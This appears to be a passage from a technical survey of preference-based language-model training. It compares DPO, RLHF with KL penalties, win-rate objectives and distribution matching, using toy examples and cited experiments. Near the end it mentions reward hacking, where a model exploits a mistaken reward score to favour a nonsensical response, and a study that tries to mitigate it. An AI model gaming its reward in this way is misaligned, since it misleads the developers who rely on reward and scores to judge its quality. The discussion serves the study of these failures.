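*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) compared the log-probability reward with an answer checker on 11 benchmarks with definite answers. Both averaged 31.5% on mathematics and science. On general knowledge and reasoning, the log-probability reward averaged 36.4% and the checker 34.6%. Dividing credit among the reasoning tokens raised the averages to 34.0% on mathematics and science and 37.0% on general knowledge and reasoning. To divide the credit, Piao and Park compare each token's probability when the prompt includes the answer with its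 probability under the reference model without the answer, and give more credit to tokens that fit the answer better. They limit the adjustment so that it can't turn a reward into a penalty, because unlimited adjustments made training unstable.

### What to log

The two models from the DPO example have the same loss, and the table shows which other measurements differ between them. The scores for A, B and C are still 0, 1 and 2.

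| Quantity | Reference model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Log-likelihood of C, the preferred response | −1.61 | −0.92 | −3.22 |
| Entropy | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| KL from the reference model | 0 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Average score of the model's responses | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Developers should record the log ratio of the trained model's likelihood to the reference model's, separately for preferred and rejected responses, on both training and held-out pairs. Pipano and colleagues track this ratio for preferred responses at several points in training. A steady fall in the ratio is a reason to check the model's current outputs.

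Entropy and KL divergence have to be estimated from fresh samples of the current model's responses. The average of log [p(y)/ref(y)] over the preference data isn't the divergence and can even be negative, as it would be under Model 2, where both responses have negative log ratios. A sharp fall in entropy is the main warning sign when a model trains on its own likelihood. Neither entropy nor divergence measures quality, though. A model that always answers C has zero entropy and a divergence of 1.61 from the reference model, which is higher than Model 2's, yet it gets the highest possible score.

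Only the last row of the table shows that Model 2 is worse than the model it started from. To fill in that row for real text, people, an answer checker or a judge not used in training must evaluate new responses from the model. In the refusal experiment, this meant counting refusals. For reasoning models, the evaluation should include sampled answers as well as the most likely one, because the two differed by almost nine points on MATH after training on log-probability.

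## Deciding whether to match a distribution or maximise a score

Judges who compare a model's new responses with an opponent's assess one response at a time, so a model that always gives the same excellent response to a prompt does very well. Researchers disagree about whether such a model is ideal or broken, and therefore about whether alignment training should match a distribution or maximise a score.

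### The case for matching

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues that reward maximisation is the wrong frame for a language model. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy for choosing the best action, but a language model is a generative model, meant to produce a varied sample of texts. If a whole response counts as one action, maximising reward just means finding the highest-scoring text. The paper argues that we wouldn't want the model to produce only that text, even if it really is the best one.

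The paper supports this by comparing methods. Maximising reward without a KL penalty leads to degenerate text. Generation with Distributional Control, which isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, trains a model to approximate a target distribution and gets results comparable with RLHF's. The paper concludes that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises a reward. But the comparison shows only that something has to keep a model near fluent text when the reward is imperfect. It doesn't show that varied output is better than the single best response when the reward is accurate.

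In a related objection, critics in online discussions argue that a model should usually converge on whichever response looks best given what it knows. If a user wants ten different ideas, they say, developers should build variety into the reward, for example by giving less credit to a response that resembles earlier ones. They regard staying close to web text as a stopgap until developers have a better reward, because web text isn't a particularly good guide to how the ten ideas should differ. They still find the KL penalty useful for slowing training enough that the reward model can keep up.

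Korbak replied that web text may have value of its own, because it contains human knowledge, reasoning and values. If its distribution is already close to what people want, training only has to adjust it, and the reward model only has to be reliable on similar text. He added that a perfect reward model may be unattainable, and that the original distribution should then keep some weight, like any prior belief when the evidence is doubtful. Most of this reply defends the original distribution as protection against a bad reward. That is a good reason to use a KL penalty today, but it would weaken as reward models improved.

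*Beyond RLHF* gives a different reason for matching a distribution, which is that a guarantee needs a stated target. Theories of DPO and theories of RLHF prove convergence to different targets, so nobody can compare their guarantees. Assuming one ideal language model as the target for both makes the comparison possible. But a win rate against a named opponent can also be stated in advance as a target, and it requires weaker assumptions.

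### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that win rate is the only evaluation of a model that is grounded in preference data. Their definition of "grounded" has two conditions:

- Suppose there is one prompt, and the model and its opponent each always give one fixed response. The evaluation must then be h(P), where P is the probability that people prefer the model's response and h is some increasing function.
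- The evaluation must weight everything by how often it occurs. If a model behaves like one model 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its evaluation must be the average of theirs in those proportions. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

The proof treats any language model as a mixture of models that each give a single response, so the second condition reduces every case to the first. The evaluation must therefore be the average of h(P) over prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses. This average is the ordinary win rate if h(P) is P, and the model's average reward minus the opponent's if h(P) is the log-odds of P and the Bradley–Terry model holds. The theorem therefore supports maximising average reward just as much as maximising win rate.

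Under the Bradley–Terry model, every choice of h and opponent leads to the same optimum, a language model that gives only the highest-scoring responses. But when preferences form a cycle, the best language model can depend on the opponent.

In the running example, the opponent is the reference model, and identical responses count as half a win. The reference model gives A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. C beats A in 88.1% of comparisons and B in 73.1%, so its win rate is 0.5 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 76.0%. The same calculation gives 56.9% for B and 35.5% for A. A model's win rate is the average of these three figures, weighted by how often it gives each response.

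| Model | A | B | C | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 50.0 |
| KL-regularised optimum, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 63.2 |
| Exponentiated reward | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 67.7 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 76.0 |

If annotators follow the Luce rule, the exponentiated reward is the distribution behind their choices. A method that recovers this distribution perfectly still has a win rate eight points lower than that of a collapsed model. This is a problem for *Beyond RLHF*, which treats a model that matches the distribution as ideal but calls win rate the most direct measure of quality in its summarisation tests.

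If two poems are equally good, the condition about mixtures requires a model that writes each half the time to get the same evaluation as a model that always writes the same one. Anyone who would rather have both poems has to reject the condition. Entropy and divergence from a target distribution both violate it, so the theorem excludes a preference for variety by assumption. It does establish the narrower point that comparisons between single responses contain no evidence that variety is worth having, so developers who want variety need another reason for it.

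One practical reason to match the distribution is that developers can still make a varied model nearly maximise the score after training. If they draw four responses from the exponentiated-reward distribution and keep the one with the highest score, they get C 98.7% of the time and a win rate of 75.7%. They can't recover A and B from a model that only answers C. This method requires four times as much generation and a reliable reward model while the system is in use.

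### Why DPO and imitation fall short of the criteria

Zhang and Ranganath judge training methods by two criteria. A method has win-rate correspondence if any improvement in its objective also improves the win rate, and win-rate consistency if the objective's optimum has the highest possible win rate. Maximising win rate directly meets both criteria. Adding a KL penalty means the method meets only weaker versions of them, because a better objective can then reflect either a higher win rate or a smaller divergence from the reference model.

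DPO fails the first criterion, partly because it trains on a fixed set of pairs. Model 1 and Model 2 from the discussion of likelihood displacement have the same DPO loss, but their win rates against the reference model are 53.8% and 37.3%. Lowering the probability Model 2 gives to B to 0.0001 reduces its loss to about a hundredth of Model 1's, but its win rate falls slightly, to 37.1%.

Fresh responses don't fully solve the problem, because the DPO loss measures how well a model's log ratios predict people's choices, not how often people choose its responses. Zhang and Ranganath construct two models to show this, using responses sampled from the current model. The model with the lower loss (0.59 against 0.64) has a lower win rate and is further from the reference model. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing between saved versions of a model by win rate instead of by loss.

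Supervised training on preferred samples means imitating the winner of each pair, and it fails both criteria. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, the target of this training is

ref(y) · (average win probability of y against the reference model) / ½

The average win probability can't exceed one, so no response can become more than twice as likely as before. The win rate of the target is

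½ + 2 · variance of the average win probability under the reference model

In the example, the target assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.355, 0.342 and 0.304, and its win rate is only 55.1%. A reference model whose responses differ more in quality leaves more room for improvement. Stricter selection, such as keeping only responses that beat most others, can also raise the win rate.

In theory, then, RLHF should do best and imitation worst. Zhang and Ranganath tested this with Pythia 2.8B on two datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. For each dataset, they trained a judge model that relabelled the comparisons and also scored the results, so its preferences were correct by definition. The table gives win rates in percent against the starting model after reinforcement learning, using either a learned reward model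 or the judge as the reward.

| β | Anthropic, learned reward | Anthropic, true judge | OpenAssistant, learned reward | OpenAssistant, true judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 48.6 | 58.5 | 46.2 |
| 0.1 | 69.4 | 50.3 | 66.7 | 53.7 |
| 0.01 | 63.9 | 55.1 | 64.0 | 44.3 |
| 0.001 | 70.5 | 42.0 | 62.1 | 49.6 |

The win rate did not rise steadily as β fell, and the true judge did worse than a learned imitation of it. Neither would happen if training reached its optimum. In five of the eight runs with the true judge, the model ended up worse than it started. Imitation performed about as well as the theory predicts, and so did DPO at higher values of β. Across all variants, the final training loss predicted the win rate much better than β, h or the choice of judge did.

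Zhang and Ranganath conclude that direct win-rate optimisation underperforms because it is hard to optimise, and they suggest repeating runs with different random seeds. Their evidence comes from one small model and one reinforcement learning algorithm. In the summarisation tests of *Beyond RLHF*, RLHF did far better than DPO, though the conditions were unequal. The difficulty of optimisation may therefore depend heavily on the settings.

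### Does a target model exist?

*Beyond RLHF* assumes that annotators' choices reveal an ideal language model. One objection is that no such model exists. People can say which of two answers they prefer, but they have no view on how often each of 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers should appear.

The paper replies that statisticians routinely make such assumptions. Logistic regression, for instance, also assumes a process that generated the data. The paper adds that the alignment problem, as usually defined, doesn't involve rewards, so a true reward is an assumption too. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* also questions whether a true reward exists. It cites two studies in which annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

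The reply is fair, but assuming a target model is a stronger assumption than assuming a true reward. A target model already includes a reward, γ times its log-probability, and adds a rule for how often each response should appear, which comparisons can't test. People who believe in a true reward also go beyond the data when they say a model should maximise it. Win rate requires neither a target model nor a true reward, because the chance that a given group of people prefers one response to another exists whether or not any scores explain it.

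A target distribution can be useful even if nobody has it in mind. Kruszewski and colleagues constructed theirs by removing wrong answers from the reference model's distribution, and they justify it by its results. On this approach, whether a target is good depends on what people will use the model for.

### Where one answer is enough

Someone who asks for the product of two numbers needs one correct answer and gains nothing from variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley accept in a footnote that the same argument can be made for translations and summaries. They still see two uses for a full distribution. Its probabilities can show how uncertain the model is, and methods that use many samples, such as taking the most common final answer, often give better results than using the single most likely output.

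Variety matters more when a model gets several attempts and a checker can recognise success. Suppose one proof strategy works for 70% of theorems and another works for the remaining 30%, but the model can't tell which theorem needs which. Always using the first strategy solves 70%, however many attempts the model gets. With two independent attempts, the best policy matches the distribution by using the first strategy 70% of the time, and it solves 79%. With more attempts, the best mix is more even. A model that remembers its first attempt and switches strategy for the second solves every theorem. This supports the critics' view that rewarding useful differences works better than relying on chance.

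Training on checkable answers often has the opposite effect. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how success over many attempts frequently falls while success on a single attempt rises. Dymetman notes that success over many attempts sometimes falls below that of the model before training. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) still treats this loss of diversity as an open problem. The tradeoff may be worthwhile for a developer who will run the model only once per question, but it is a bad one for a developer searching for a difficult proof over many attempts.

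### Contested questions

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. An accurate reward model scores the first response only 0.04 higher. A model that maximises reward nevertheless always gives the first response and never the one that 49% of people prefer.

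A KL penalty doesn't reliably make a model match the split in people's preferences, even when the reward is perfect. If 51% of people prefer one response and the reference model gives both equally often, the optimum gives the majority response 51% of the time at β = 1, but 98% at β = 0.01. If the reference model gives the minority response 90% of the time, the optimum at β = 1 gives the majority response 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with an entropy term, like the one in *Beyond RLHF*, so that the optimum gives the majority response 51% of the time whatever the reference model's probabilities. To avoid gibberish, they apply the term only to responses that resemble natural language.

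In their experiments, this reduced the divergence between the language model and the distribution implied by the reward from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Their method aims at that distribution, so the result shows that the training works, but not that users are better off. Someone who asks a contested question once sees only one response, so a model that picks a side at random is little help. It would usually be more useful to explain both views and how many people hold each. Matching the distribution is more appropriate when a researcher wants many samples to represent a population, provided that the pooled comparisons reveal how its views are distributed.

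### Creative writing

Variety matters most clearly for creative requests, because many responses can be equally good and users often ask for several. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes how training on average reward suppresses equally valid alternatives, and aims for groups of responses that are good, diverse and free of repetition. Training on a score for the whole group still maximises a score, but that score can reward variety, which an average over single responses can't.

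Matching the reference model isn't ideal for creative writing either, since it preserves the model's biases, such as favouring one kind of poem over another that is just as good. GX-Chen and colleagues' adjusted rewards remove these biases. One could describe this as matching a better distribution or maximising a better reward, and the choice of description makes little difference here.

Developers can easily overlook the loss of variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes runs in which the reward rises, the KL divergence stabilises and every output scores well, while the model produces an ever narrower range of text. Win rate doesn't reveal this narrowing either, because judges see one response from each model at a time. To detect it, developers have to show judges several responses to the same prompt or measure diversity separately.

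### What a KL penalty can't fix

A KL penalty protects best against mistakes on responses that the reference model almost never gives. Suppose the running example also includes a nonsensical response, D, with a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken score of 10. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives D only 0.8% of the time. At β = 0.5, it gives D 97% of the time, so a modest reduction in β can remove the protection.

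The penalty is also small for rare failures. A model that gives D 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model has a divergence of 0.08, compared with 1.61 for a model that always answers C, although D has become 10,000 times as likely. A low divergence therefore doesn't show that a model is safe when even occasional failures would be serious.

Mistakes on common responses are even harder to handle. Suppose the reward model swaps the scores of A and C, so that the worst response gets the highest score. The table shows the optimum's percentage win rate against the reference model under people's real preferences.

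| β | Correct reward | A and C swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| 1 | 63.2 | 40.9 |
| 0.1 | 76.0 | 35.5 |

A strong penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward, but it limits the benefit of a correct one in much the same way, because nothing in the formula distinguishes the two. A reward can be wrong because the annotators are unrepresentative. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* points out that many studies recruited annotators from only one or two parts of the world, and that annotators may favour particular varieties of language. Such a bias affects ordinary responses, which the reference model gives all the time.

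Most recent experiments use correct rewards, so they show the penalty's drawbacks more clearly than its protection. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of training on mathematics problems, but accuracy was substantially lower than with the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that the penalty preserves diversity but somewhat reduces training accuracy if the starting model is reasonably capable, and that it may limit how much a weak model improves. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reports that collapse can persist even when developers tune training carefully.

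Testing whether a KL penalty protects against reward hacking requires a true reward to compare with the learned one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used both, and periodically resetting the reference model outperformed lowering the KL coefficient β only on the true reward.
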